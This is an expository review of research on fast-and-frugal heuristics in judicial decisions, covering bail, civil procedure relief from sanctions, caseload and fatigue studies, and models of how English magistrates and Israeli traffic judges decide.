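# Fast-and-frugal heuristics in judicial decisions: when simple rules are accurate and when they become bias

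## What fast-and-frugal heuristics are and what judges are asked to weigh

A fast-and-frugal heuristic is a decision rule that uses a few pieces of information, stops as soon as one of them settles the matter, and ignores the rest. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1990s to explain how people decide under uncertainty with little time and limited knowledge, and some of them later studied judges. Such rules fit awkwardly in courts because the law often requires judges to consider all the relevant information.

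English bail law is a typical example. When magistrates adjourn a criminal case, they must either release the defendant until the next hearing or keep the defendant in custody. Under the Bail Act 1976, most defendants have a right to bail, which the court may refuse if there are "substantial grounds" for believing that the defendant would abscond, offend or obstruct justice. To judge those risks, the court must consider a list of factors, including the seriousness of the offence and the strength of the defendant's community ties, along with anything else that appears relevant. The list assigns no weights to these factors and includes no rule for deciding what to do when a defendant faces a serious charge but has a stable home life. Lawyers call this kind of rule a multifactor test. Some tests have longer lists, and one English rule of civil procedure used to list nine factors.

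In *Group Report*, which came out of a workshop of lawyers and psychologists, Piperides, Allen and colleagues (2006) trace the ideal behind such lists to what the legal scholar Herbert Packer called the due process model of criminal justice. A judge who follows this model searches all the relevant information, gives each item its proper weight, and combines everything into a balanced decision. Packer's opposing model, crime control, puts speed and finality first. Piperides and colleagues conclude that, by the due process standard, a judge who relies on a simple heuristic is "not serving justice, as we presently know it".

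The law does not always follow this ideal, though. Piperides and colleagues point to how German civil courts screen lawsuits. The court first assumes that everything the plaintiff alleges is true and asks whether the law would then support the claim. If not, the case ends without the court considering the defendant's side. If so, the court asks whether the defendant disputes the relevant facts or raises a defence. If the defendant does neither, the plaintiff wins. The court hears evidence only if both questions leave the case open. This procedure is a fast-and-frugal rule, and few people would consider it unlawful.

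### Weighing the cues, or stopping at one

In psychology, a cue is a piece of information that someone uses to reach a judgment. In a multifactor test, the cues are usually the factors. To see how weighing cues differs from stopping at one, suppose a court has released two defendants, Adams and Brown, but can supervise only one, and wants to pick the one more likely to miss the next hearing. It has four cues, and a careful official has given each a weight.

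| Cue | Weight | Adams | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed an earlier hearing | 4 | yes | no |
| Serious charge | 2 | no | yes |
| No fixed address | 2 | no | yes |
| No job | 1 | no | yes |
| Total | | 4 | 5 |

Adding up the weights makes Brown the greater risk, because the three weaker cues together outweigh Brown's better record on the strongest cue. A rule that lets weaker cues outweigh a stronger one is called compensatory.

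A judge could also decide the same case with take-the-best, the most studied of the fast-and-frugal heuristics. *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* (Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer, 2022) breaks the heuristic into three steps: the judge goes through the cues in order of validity, stops at the first cue on which the two people differ, and chooses the person to whom that cue points. If no cue separates them, the judge guesses. If an earlier missed hearing is the most valid cue, the search ends on the first line of the table and the answer is Adams, regardless of the charge, the address or the job. Take-the-best is noncompensatory, which means that no amount of evidence further down the list can overturn the cue that decided.

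A cue's validity is C/(C + W), where C and W are the numbers of correct and wrong inferences it gives when it distinguishes between two options. For example, a court could compare 100 past pairs of defendants in which one had missed a hearing before and the other had not, and in which exactly one of the two failed to appear next time. If the defendant who had missed a hearing before was the one who failed to appear in 80 pairs, the cue's validity is 80/(80 + 20), or 0.8. Pairs in which both defendants had the same record are not counted.

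The two methods can also agree. If the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, Adams scores 8 and Brown scores 7. Each weight is now larger than the sum of all the weights below it, so adding everything up gives the same answer as the top cue alone. This pattern is part of the mathematical explanation for why ignoring information can work well, but how often real cues follow it is an empirical question. The table can't show whether Adams or Brown is the greater risk, because that depends on what people like them actually do.

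A bail decision is usually a yes-or-no choice about one defendant, so take-the-best does not fit it directly. Researchers instead use a closely related rule, the matching heuristic, which checks a few cues in order and predicts a punitive decision, such as custody, as soon as one cue has its critical value. This rule can be drawn as a fast-and-frugal tree, which has an exit after every question. With three yes-or-no cues, such a tree has four exits, while a full tree covering every combination of answers has eight.

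### Two research traditions

In 1974, before research on fast-and-frugal heuristics began, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge uncertain things by substituting an easier question for a harder one. For example, someone asked how many Germans attended a conference may try to recall names and judge by how easily they come to mind. Kahneman and Tversky called this availability. It often works, but its errors are predictable. People may not recall everyone and so estimate too low, or they may overestimate the size of an especially memorable group. This research programme, usually called heuristics-and-biases, uses such characteristic errors as evidence of the mental process that produced them.

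Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development asked instead when a simple rule succeeds. Their central concept is ecological rationality, the fit between a heuristic and the structure of the environment where it is used. Wang and colleagues credit the idea to Herbert Simon, who compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the mind as one blade and the task as the other. On this view, it makes little sense to call take-the-best rational or irrational in general, because it suits some environments and fails in others. Researchers can find out which by testing it against rival models on real data.

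Much of the apparent conflict comes from the two groups studying different things. Piperides and colleagues picture a grid of heuristics and environments. Gigerenzer's group has mostly explored the squares where the heuristic suits the environment, while researchers in the Kahneman and Tversky tradition have mostly explored mismatches between people's judgments and the laws of logic and probability. Both sets of findings can be true of the same person. Kahneman later made a similar point, in a passage that Collins quotes in *Kahneman’s optimistic view of the mind*, when he said that Gigerenzer's heuristics were different from the ones he and Tversky had studied.

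Some of the conflict is real, however, including a dispute over what counts as a mistake. In the best-known experiment of the heuristics-and-biases programme, people read a description of a woman named Linda that suggests she is a feminist, then say whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% choose the second, although a combination of two things can never be more probable than one of them alone. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, objected that "probable" in ordinary English can also mean "plausible", and that working out what a speaker means is intelligent behaviour. When researchers ask about frequencies instead, such as how many women like Linda are bank tellers, the error rate falls to 20% or less. Kahneman and Tversky answered that judgments of frequency also show large,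 systematic biases. Gigerenzer did not deny this, but replied that the useful task is to build models that predict when people will err.

Gigerenzer considered labels such as "representativeness" (judging by resemblance) and "anchoring" (starting from a convenient number and adjusting too little) too vague to test. A researcher can attribute neglect of background statistics to representativeness and overreliance on them to anchoring, so the labels can account for opposite results. Take-the-best is precise enough to run on a computer, but that does not show that people use it. In the passage that Collins quotes, Kahneman accepted that the simulations showed such heuristics could work in some real situations, but he called the evidence that people actually think this way "thin and contested".

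They also differ over how hard the errors are to correct. Kahneman and Tversky described the errors as persistent and compared them to visual illusions. Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, reports that only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out a woman's chance of having breast cancer after a positive mammogram when given the figures as conditional probabilities. After training in how to convert those figures into counts of people, 87% could. This is strong evidence that presentation matters for this sort of problem, but weaker evidence about a crowded courtroom, where nobody converts the figures and there may be no figures.

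Courts also differ from both programmes' standard tasks because the people who supply the cues want to win. Piperides and colleagues give the example of jurors who hear two opposing experts and believe the one with better credentials. Relying on that one cue may be sensible, but lawyers know that jurors do this and hire experts for their credentials, which makes the cue less valid.

### Describing a judge, getting it right, and erring in one direction

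If a single cue predicts nearly all of a court's bail decisions, it has high utilization validity, which measures how well a cue predicts the judge's own decision, right or wrong. Cue validity measures how well a cue predicts the fact that the judge is trying to assess, such as whether a defendant will abscond. If a magistrate always follows the prosecutor's request, that request has perfect utilization validity, even if prosecutors are no better than chance at predicting who will abscond.

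A simple rule raises three separate questions: whether it describes the judge's decisions, whether it is accurate, and whether its errors are systematic. High accuracy doesn't rule out systematic errors, because a rule that is right 90% of the time may make most of its mistakes about the same kind of person.

Piperides and colleagues describe a judicial shortcut for which we can at least partly answer all three questions. In American child abuse cases, judges must decide whether a child's nightmares are relevant evidence. Some appear to admit this evidence because abused children often have nightmares. This shortcut, which Piperides and colleagues call the frequency heuristic, ignores how often other children have nightmares. Research they cite found nightmares equally common in both groups, and if that is right, nightmares are not evidence of abuse. By contrast, doctors find gonorrhoea in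 fewer than 5% of sexually abused children, but it is powerful evidence of abuse because it is almost unknown in children who have had no sexual contact. The shortcut therefore errs predictably, overrating symptoms that are common in all children and underrating rare ones that are strong evidence of abuse. Piperides and colleagues say nobody knows how often judges make this error or what its consequences are.

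### What "accurate" can mean in court

The cleanest standard of accuracy is a later event, such as whether a released defendant comes to the next hearing. A researcher can compare that outcome with the prediction, but the court sees it only for defendants it released, a difficulty known as selective labels. English magistrates have had no formal system for learning the outcomes, so they have had little chance to find out which cues work. A single absconder does not prove a judge wrong, so the fair test is a judge's record over many cases. *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings*, from the U.S. Department of Justice, notes that under American federal law, conditions of release need only "reasonably" assure that the defendant will appear, not guarantee it.

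The record should also separate two types of error, detaining someone who would have come back to court and releasing someone who will not. With the same information, a court can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. The layout of a fast-and-frugal tree sets this trade-off. Wang and colleagues explain that moving the exits that lead to an alarm nearer the top produces more false alarms and fewer misses. A bail tree that can send a defendant to custody at every question is therefore cautious, whatever its overall accuracy. Data cannot settle whether that caution is right, because the answer depends on how bad one thinks each error is.

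When no later event can show whether a judge was right, researchers may compare the judge's decision with the view of experts or a higher court. Both standards are weaker than they look. In an experiment that Piperides and colleagues describe, expert psychologists judged written accounts that the experimenter knew to be true or false. The experts were right 66% of the time, doing well on true accounts and badly on false ones. A judge who agreed with them perfectly would have made the same errors. Appeal courts decide questions of law afresh but generally defer to the trial court on the facts, so when they uphold a ruling, it may mean only that they found it reasonable.

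Another standard is fidelity to the law, meaning that the judge considered what the law requires and left out what it forbids. A rule can pass every test of prediction and still fail to meet this standard. Haidt, Baer and colleagues (2006), in *Group Report*, a companion paper on how heuristics figure in making law, point to the constitutional bans on using factors such as race and sex, and to the need for judges to list their reasons so that other courts can review them. Engel (2001), in *Psychological research on heuristics meets the law*, accepts that heuristics often do nearly as well as full reasoning, or even better, but doubts that they suit judges. A court often has little chance to verify the information that a heuristic needs, and the public may not see the resulting judgment as legitimate.

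Some legal questions have no observable outcome against which to check the decision. A criminal trial decides whether the evidence proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is not the same as whether the defendant did it, and no later event reveals how much doubt was reasonable. Some legal rules also serve a purpose other than accuracy. Courts treat a signature on a standard-form contract as consent to the terms, even though hardly anyone reads them, because commerce depends on such contracts being binding. The rule therefore should not be judged by how accurately signatures indicate real consent.

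### Bias, noise and statistical bias

Gigerenzer defines a bias as a systematic discrepancy between the average judgment of a person or group and a true value or norm. Suppose that 20% of a group of defendants miss their hearings. If one judge's estimates for members of the group range from 10% to 30% and average 20%, the individual estimates are unreliable, but this is noise rather than bias because they don't lean in either direction. Another judge who estimates 30% every time is perfectly consistent but biased, because the average estimate is 10 percentage points too high.

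Averages can also hide a bias. A judge might put the risk at 30% for defendants without a fixed address and 10% for those with one, when the true figure is 20% for both. If the court sees equal numbers of each, the judge's average estimate is exactly right, but the judge still overestimates the risk for every defendant without a fixed address. Systematic bias here therefore means error in a predictable direction for an identifiable kind of case, and finding it requires looking at each kind of case separately.

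Gigerenzer also warns of the opposite mistake, the "bias bias": seeing systematic bias where there is only random error or no verifiable error. One needless detention of a homeless defendant is a mistake, but only repeated ones would show a pattern. The warning is fair, but researchers can still test for bias when the correct decision can't be observed. If a researcher gives judges files that differ only in a fact the law tells them to ignore, and their decisions shift, that fact is influencing them, whatever the correct decision was.

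Statistical bias is a property of a prediction model, and is often confused with the other kind of bias because they share a name. Wang and colleagues give the standard breakdown: total error = bias² + variance + irreducible error. Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction when the model is fitted to many different samples. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next. A rule that uses only earlier missed hearings is statistically biased by design, because it treats everyone with a clean record alike even though those people differ, and more data can't correct that. The rule can still have a lower total error than a complicated model if the complicated model has too little data to learn from.

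A rule's statistical bias does not determine whether it is unfair to anyone. A crude rule may spread its mistakes across all kinds of defendants, while a sophisticated model with almost no statistical bias can repeat a court's unfairness. If the court detained homeless people too readily, a model fitted to its past decisions would recommend detaining them too readily as well.

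## Do long lists of factors push judges toward simpler rules?

The English rule with nine factors was rule 3.9 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which govern civil cases in England and Wales. A party who misses a deadline or disobeys a court order can face a sanction as severe as losing the right to defend the case. Rule 3.9 set out how judges should decide whether to lift the sanction, which lawyers call granting relief from sanctions. Until April 2013, the judge had to consider "all the circumstances", including the nine listed factors.

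In *Simplifying Legal Decisions*, the legal scholar Inbar Levy (2017) argues that judges can't do what a rule like this requires, a problem Levy calls factor overload. The argument starts from the psychologist Robyn Dawes's finding that experts are good at picking out the considerations relevant to a decision but bad at combining them. A judge can easily see that a prompt application counts in a party's favour and that a poor excuse counts against it. It is much harder to say how prompt an application must be to make up for a poor excuse, and every added factor brings more such comparisons. Levy expects an overloaded judge to leave some factors out without noticing. Since the rule doesn't rank the factors, it doesn't affect which ones drop out, and the judge ends up deciding much as if there were no list.

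The procedure scholar Adrian Zuckerman, whom Levy quotes, had already made a similar point without drawing on psychology. He said that as a list of factors grows, each factor counts for less and the judge has more freedom. The Court of Appeal did little to limit that freedom. It told judges to "stand back" and assess everything together instead of counting how many factors favoured each side.

If Levy's argument is right, people who apply nine factors should reach about the same decisions as people who have no factors, while people with a short list should decide differently and agree with each other more.

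### One case, three versions of the rule

To test this, Levy asked 148 people to decide a simplified version of a real case. *Behavioural Analysis of Civil Procedure Rules* (Levy, 2014), an earlier doctoral thesis, reproduces the survey. A sportswear maker called Fabric sues a company called Omega for dealing in counterfeits. Omega disobeys six court orders, some with a warning that its defence will fail automatically if it does not comply. The defence fails, and Fabric wins without a trial. A day before the final judgment, Omega asks for relief and a full trial.

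| Factor in the old rule | What participants knew about Omega |
|---|---|
| Interests of the administration of justice | Arguable either way |
| Promptness of the application | Omega applied a day before final judgment |
| Whether the failure was intentional | No information |
| Whether there was a good explanation | Omega was struggling to run its business and the litigation at once |
| Compliance with other rules and orders | Omega had disobeyed six court orders |
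| Whether the party or its lawyer caused the failure | Omega blamed its own workload |
| Whether the trial date was still achievable | No information |
| Effect of the failure on each party | No information |
| Effect of relief on each party | Omega would get a trial and Fabric would lose its judgment |

One group saw all nine factors, another saw three drawn at random for each participant so that no particular factor could determine the result, and the last saw only the instruction to consider all the circumstances. Levy treated refusing relief as the right answer because the Court of Appeal had unanimously refused it in the real case, *Fred Perry v Brands Plaza Trading*, and later judges and scholars had approved of that decision.

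| Factors listed | Told to consider "all the circumstances" | Participants | Refused relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | yes | 50 | 50% |
| Three, drawn at random | no | 48 | 71% |
| None | yes | 50 | 48% |

The difference between three factors and nine was statistically significant (p = 0.035), as was the difference between three and none (p = 0.02). If the three-factor and nine-factor versions of the rule had the same effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 3.5% of the time. Levy concludes that people given too many factors "defaulted to a coin flip", while a short list nudged them towards the right answer.

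### What else could explain the result

The difference between the three-factor and nine-factor groups is barely statistically significant. In the three-factor group, 34 of the 48 participants refused relief. If one of them had granted it, the p-value would have been about 0.06, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The match between nine factors and none doesn't establish that a long list works like no list, because with 50 people in each group, the data are compatible with a true difference of almost 20 percentage points in either direction.

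A more serious problem, also visible in the table of results, is that the groups' rules differed in more than the number of factors, which Levy describes as the only difference. In the wording reproduced in Levy's thesis, the nine-factor and no-factor rules both included an instruction to consider "all the circumstances", but the three-factor rule left that phrase out. The two groups that saw the phrase split almost evenly on whether to grant relief, while the group that didn't see it mostly refused. An instruction to consider everything may make people more forgiving, however many factors follow it. A fourth group, with three factors and the phrase, would have separated the two explanations. The answer also matters for drafting, because the 2013 amendment shortened the list but kept the phrase.

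Even if the number of factors did cause the difference, the experiment can't show whether participants with three factors were more accurate or just stricter. They refused relief more often, which was the right answer in this case, but they might have done worse in a case where the court should have forgiven the breach. Testing that would take at least one such case.

A related objection to the standard of correctness is that the court in *Fred Perry* may have been applying a coming reform early, since one of its three appeal judges, Lord Justice Jackson, had led the review of civil costs that recommended making courts less tolerant of delay. Levy replies that Jackson said the court had to refuse relief "on the rules as they stand". This is a good answer, and six breached orders make a strong case for refusal. But how forgiving a court should be is partly a question of policy, as Levy's pilot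 study on law students shows. Students taught by Zuckerman, who had influenced the amendment, tended to refuse relief more than the others did.

Because of this, Levy switched to participants without legal training, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. This excluded people who already had views on the rule, but also anyone who knew how to use it. A judge who has decided hundreds of these applications has precedents to follow and lawyers to argue the points that matter. That experience might make nine factors manageable, or it might have led the judge to look at only two of them out of habit. Levy accepts that only further research on judges could show whether they cope better than other experts.

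The random choice of factors also makes the result harder to interpret. There are 84 ways to draw three factors from nine. One participant might have drawn Omega's record, timing and excuse, which all favour refusal, while another drew factors the description didn't address. If people do better with three factors because they can weigh them properly, it should matter a great deal which three they have. Levy compares only the group averages, and no participant used a short list chosen by an expert.

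Levy also mentions an explanation that doesn't involve overload, based on an experiment by the legal scholar Dan Simon. Participants acted as the judge in an ambiguous civil case with six arguments on each side. Before deciding, they gave the arguments moderate ratings. Afterwards, whichever side they had chosen, they agreed strongly with its arguments, disagreed with the other side's, and felt confident. Levy calls this the coherence effect, and suggests that a short list may make it easier to see a clear reason for one result. Simon's finding is also a reason to be less trusting of judicial opinions as records of how judges decided. A judge who finds that all nine factors favour the same party may have decided on one or two and then come to see the others as favouring that party too.

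Levy's analysis doesn't directly show whether long lists push people toward simpler rules, because it compares verdicts and not how people reached them. An even split could mean that participants were guessing, that each relied on one favourite factor, or that all of them weighed everything carefully and disagreed. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to collect many decisions from the same person and check whether one or two cues predict them.

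### Jam, job candidates and the cost of weighing

The psychology behind factor overload comes partly from studies of shopping. In the best known, by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, a grocery store offered customers a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams. About 30% of those who saw the small display bought a jam, compared with 3% of those who saw the large one. Iyengar and Lepper also found that students were more likely to write an optional essay when given 6 topics instead of 30.

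Later work has made this effect, known as choice overload, look much less general. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of virtually zero. Results varied considerably between studies, and Scheibehenne's own attempt to repeat the jam study, in an upscale German supermarket, found no harm from the larger display. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, conducted a meta-analysis of 99 observations and found a significant overall effect once they accounted for the conditions in each experiment. They identified four conditions that matter: how complex the set of options is, how difficult the task is, how uncertain people are about what they want, and what they are trying to achieve. The two conclusions are compatible,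 since adding options sometimes causes trouble but does not reliably do so.

Judges regularly have to justify their decisions, which may contribute to choice overload. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a set of experiments by Scheibehenne and colleagues in which having to justify a choice was the only suspected cause of overload that made a difference.

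A shopper chooses one of 24 jams, while a judge has only two options, granting or refusing relief, and is supposed to use all nine factors to choose between them. Levy recognises this difference and cites a study closer to the judge's task, in which the psychologist Danielle Timmermans asked people to choose a new associate professor from 3, 6 or 9 candidates. They had information on either 5 or 12 attributes of each candidate, such as age and research experience. With more candidates, people used more information in total but less about each candidate, and more of them eliminated candidates for failing on a single attribute.

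This is good evidence that people simplify as a task grows. The eliminating strategy is also close to the fast-and-frugal rules described earlier, since one bad attribute is enough to rule out an alternative. But the finding is about adding alternatives. Levy takes the research to show that trouble starts at around six alternatives and is therefore certain with the nine items in rule 3.9. That inference treats factors as if they were alternatives, but a judge applying rule 3.9 has only two alternatives, however long the list of factors is.

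*The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), by John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, gives a better reason to expect simplification. It treats the choice of a decision method as a trade-off between effort and accuracy, and measures effort by counting elementary mental steps, such as reading a piece of information, multiplying it by a weight, adding or comparing. Fully weighing nine factors in a yes-or-no case would take 36 steps, because a judge would read nine facts and nine weights, do nine multiplications and eight additions, and compare the total with a threshold. Three factors would take 12 steps. A rule that uses only the most important factor takes about two steps, reading the fact and comparing it with a critical value, however long the list is.

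A longer list makes weighing take more effort, while a simple rule takes no more than before. On this account, people who face a long list should move towards simple rules, especially when they are short of time. Payne and colleagues' computer simulations suggest that this is often sensible. Some simple methods came close to the accuracy of full weighing with far less effort, and under severe time limits they could be more accurate than a weighing process that ran out of time halfway. But the simulations assume that the decision maker knows which factors matter most. A judge who instead keeps the factors that are easiest to assess saves the same effort but may be less accurate. The trademark scholar Barton Beebe thinks judges keep the right factors, and Levy disagrees.

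The two theories also predict different effects of extra time. If judges simplify to save effort, they should combine more of the factors when given more time, but if they cannot combine nine factors, extra time should help much less.

### Tired judges and busy courts

Research on how pressure affects judges has mostly tested pressures other than long lists of factors, such as heavy caseloads and fatigue. A long list adds work to each case, while a heavy caseload reduces the time for each case, even if the legal test is simple. Fatigue affects a judge over the course of a day, whatever the test or the caseload.

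In their famous 2011 study of fatigue, *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges, whose working days were split into three sessions by two food breaks. The judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down until they take the easier option of leaving things as they are, which for a prisoner means staying in prison.

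Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the order of the cases was not random. The parole boards tried to hear all the prisoners from one prison before taking a break, and within each group prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers, so the success rate would fall as a break approached even if the judges did not tire. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation.

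Andreas Glöckner raised a different problem in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (2016). Rulings in a prisoner's favour took about seven minutes and refusals about five. If a judge who can guess roughly how long a case will take avoids starting a long one just before lunch, the last cases of the session will be mostly short ones, and short ones are mostly refusals. Glöckner simulated judges whose decisions did not depend on fatigue and still got a substantial decline in favourable rulings. He concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect, though a smaller one remains possible. It is also hard to believe that hunger alone caused a drop from 65% to nearly zero. In any case, the first and last prisoners of the session faced the same legal test, so the original study gives no evidence about long lists of factors.

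The evidence on caseload is better. Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, used an Israeli experiment with evening hearings. (Weinshall is the Weinshall-Margel of the parole dispute.) In 2012 the courts appointed six senior registrars, who have a judge's powers in small civil cases, to two of the country's six court districts. The courts chose those districts for practical reasons, such as parking and security guards already on duty in the evening, not because of their judges' performance. The appointments cut each civil judge's caseload there by about 14%.

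Engel and Weinshall drew a random sample of 2,085 small claims from all six districts, before and after the change, and left out cases that the new registrars decided. Small claims suit this comparison because they resemble each other, rarely involve lawyers, and are assigned to judges more or less at random in these courts.

| | Districts with new registrars, 2011 to 2014 | Other districts, 2011 to 2014 |
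|---|---|---|
| Judge decided the case on the merits | 20% to 42% | 21% to 21% |
| Judge heard a witness | 55% to 67% | 58% to 56% |
| Judge wrote a ruling in chambers | 46% to 66% | 52% to 54% |
| Average length of ruling, in pages | 1.42 to 2.48 | 1.62 to 1.50 |
| Plaintiff won the full claim | 9% to 26% | 11% to 10% |
| Average share of the claim recovered | 32% to 47% | 34% to 36% |

Judges with fewer cases did more work on each one, and the results changed too. Most of these differences held up under several statistical checks, but the difference in witnesses disappeared when Engel and Weinshall controlled for the details of the cases. The changes are large for a 14% cut in caseload. The treated group had only two districts, so something else that happened there between 2011 and 2014 could have contributed, but a general trend is unlikely because the other four districts were stable.

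It is less clear why plaintiffs gained. More of them won complete victories once the pressure on judges eased, but Engel and Weinshall found no significant change in how many won at least something. This fits better with their suggestion that busy judges prefer a result in between, because neither side is then likely to appeal, than with another suggestion, that overworked judges leave things as they are, which in a civil case means rejecting the claim. If that were the main reason, more plaintiffs should have won at least something when the pressure eased. Settlements also became less common, and a plaintiff who settles usually accepts less than the full claim.

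The study doesn't show that judges were splitting the difference, which would be a very simple rule. Engel and Weinshall measured how much work judges did and who won, not which facts the judges relied on. They also say that the correct outcome of these claims is unknown, so the extra work may have made decisions more accurate or just more generous to plaintiffs. The finding still gives some support to the theory of effort and accuracy, because judges who had more time used it on their cases, as we would expect if lack of time was part of what had held them back.

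Some of the earlier research that Engel and Weinshall review comes closer to showing that judges simplify their decisions. Sentencing guidelines give American federal judges a default sentence, from which they may depart if the case warrants it. One study found that judges with heavy caseloads less often went below the guidelines in cases that may have deserved it, so defendants spent longer in prison. The simpler rule here is to keep to the guidelines, and its errors, if they are errors, lead to longer sentences. But a study of judges in Pennsylvania found no significant link between caseload and sentences.

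Busy courts save time in different ways. *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure* compares how two American federal appeal courts, the Second and Ninth Circuits, responded to a rising workload. Judges in the Ninth Circuit wrote fewer dissents, while the Second Circuit reversed fewer lower-court decisions and took longer to decide. Fewer dissents mainly mean less writing, but a lower reversal rate could be more serious for litigants because more of the lower courts' mistakes may stand.

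## How few facts predict bail, traffic and sentencing decisions

To find out which facts a judge relies on, researchers collect many of the judge's decisions and record what the judge knew in each case. They then look for a rule that would have produced the same decisions from those facts, or cues. Psychologists call this judgment analysis. Its advantage is that it does not depend on what judges say about their own reasoning.

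A rule that reproduces past decisions can still be the wrong one, because a flexible model also fits coincidences in the sample. If the sample's only three defendants named Smith all went to prison, a flexible enough model will predict prison for anyone named Smith. Pitt and Myung argue in *When a good fit can be bad* that researchers should therefore judge a model by how well it generalises beyond the data used to build it. Researchers usually do this by building the rule on some of the cases, the modelling set, and testing it on the rest, the holdout set.

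### Two models of a bail decision

The best-known studies of this kind are about English magistrates, who deal with the great majority of criminal cases. *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, a doctoral thesis by Dhami (2001), describes them as mostly lay people who work part-time and sit in small groups called benches. A small number are paid lawyers. Magistrates can grant bail unconditionally or with conditions, typically about where the defendant lives. Dhami's models treat both conditional bail and custody as punitive, so they predict only whether a decision is punitive.

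One of the models is the matching heuristic. The researcher builds it from the modelling set and then applies it to new cases:

1. For each cue, find the value that the court treated punitively most often. This is the cue's critical value.
2. Rank the cues by utilization validity, which here means the share of cases with the critical value that ended in a punitive decision.
3. Choose how many cues to search. Try the top cue alone, then the top two, then the top three and so on, and keep the number that reproduces the most decisions.
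4. In a new case, check that many cues in order. At the first critical value, stop and predict a punitive decision. If no cue has its critical value, predict a non-punitive one.

*On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* (Leiser and Schatzberg, 2008) illustrates the first two steps with two made-up cues, each with two possible values.

| Cue | Punitive decisions, first value | Punitive decisions, second value | Critical value | Utilization validity |
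|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | second | 0.50 |
| B | 75% | 70% | first | 0.75 |

Cue B has the higher utilization validity, so the heuristic checks it first. If a new defendant has B's first value, the heuristic predicts a punitive decision without checking A.

The rival model is Franklin's rule, named after Benjamin Franklin, who recommended making hard decisions by weighing the reasons on each side. It multiplies every cue by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts a punitive decision if the total reaches a threshold. The weights and threshold also come from the modelling set. A cue's weight is the highest share of punitive decisions among its values, so A would get 0.50 and B 0.75. The threshold is the average total across the cases. Franklin's rule is compensatory, meaning that several weak cues can outweigh a strong one.

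The two models can disagree about the same defendant. In one of Dhami's examples, the weighted cues add up to 2.84, below the threshold of 3.52, so Franklin's rule predicts unconditional bail. The matching heuristic stops when it finds a critical value on one cue and predicts a punitive decision. The magistrates' decision was punitive. Franklin's rule got the case wrong because most of the other facts favoured the defendant and together outweighed the one that seems to have mattered to the court.

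### Bail hearings in two London courts

Dhami and Ayton (2001) asked magistrates to make bail decisions in realistic hypothetical cases, then compared how well the matching heuristic and two weighing models described each magistrate's decisions. The heuristic did better. In the heuristic's account, most magistrates decided on one cue, but the cue varied between them. Some relied on facts that bail law requires them to consider, while others relied on characteristics of the defendant or on cues related to crime control.

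The magistrates didn't seem to be aware of this. When Dhami asked which facts influenced them, they did not report the cues from outside the law. Most were somewhat inconsistent, and all departed from the majority's decision in some cases, yet all were highly confident. Another of Dhami's experiments tested schemes that supply extra information about defendants. The information made magistrates more confident but did not affect their decisions, which is what we would expect if they had already stopped looking for more facts.

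Written cases leave out much of what happens in a courtroom, so Dhami also observed real hearings. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) reports the results for 342 bail decisions in two London courts, with 25 cues recorded for each. The matching heuristic searched only about three of them. On new cases in one court, it predicted 91.8% of decisions, compared with 86.3% for Franklin's rule. In the other court, it predicted 85.4%, compared with 73.4% for Franklin's rule, which made nearly twice as many wrong predictions there.

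In one of the courts, the heuristic used three yes-or-no questions: whether the prosecution opposed bail or asked for conditions, whether a previous bench had imposed conditions or ordered custody, and whether the police had done so. If any answer was yes, the heuristic predicted a punitive decision. Otherwise, it predicted unconditional bail. All three questions are about what another official had already decided or requested, so an early mistake could pass from one hearing to the next. They don't directly cover the offence or the defendant's community ties, which the Bail Act requires magistrates to consider.

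Dhami's study shows that earlier decisions had high utilization validity, but nobody checked whether the defendants later absconded or offended, so Dhami says the study does not measure accuracy.

The figures also put defendants who are jailed in the same "punitive" category as those who go home on condition of living at a certain address. A model could therefore predict perfectly which defendants get unconditional bail without predicting which of the others are jailed.

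### Two traffic judges in Israel

Leiser and Schatzberg tried to reproduce Dhami's result in a different kind of court. They coded 639 closed files from two traffic judges in a large Israeli town, 351 from Judge A and 288 from Judge B. Both judges had heavy caseloads and only a few minutes for each case. The researchers also sat in on about 60 trials and chose their cues partly from the judges' remarks, such as their irritation with defendants who failed to turn up. Both judges declined to discuss how they made their decisions.

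The cues included how serious the offence was, how many previous offences the driver had, whether the driver was hurt, and whether the driver came to court. Sentences were harder to code because a judge could combine a fine, a licence suspension and a prison term (normally offered as an alternative to paying). Leiser and Schatzberg asked four traffic lawyers to rate the severity of 54 combinations, hoping to use their average as a scale. The lawyers disagreed so much that an average would have meant little, so the researchers gave the three components equal weight. They called the harsher half of the sentences punitive, so a coin flip would predict about 50% of the decisions.

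The first step of the matching heuristic is ambiguous. The value that a court "treated punitively most often" could be the one with the most punitive decisions or the one with the highest rate of them. Suppose a judge has sentenced 400 men, 300 of them harshly, and 100 women, 90 of them harshly. The critical value is "man" by count but "woman" by rate, because the judge was harsh to 75% of men and 90% of women. Dhami's 2003 study used counts. This shortens the search, because a common value soon turns up, but the prediction often rests on a less reliable cue. In the traffic files, using rates instead raised the heuristic's accuracy on new cases from 57% to 61%.

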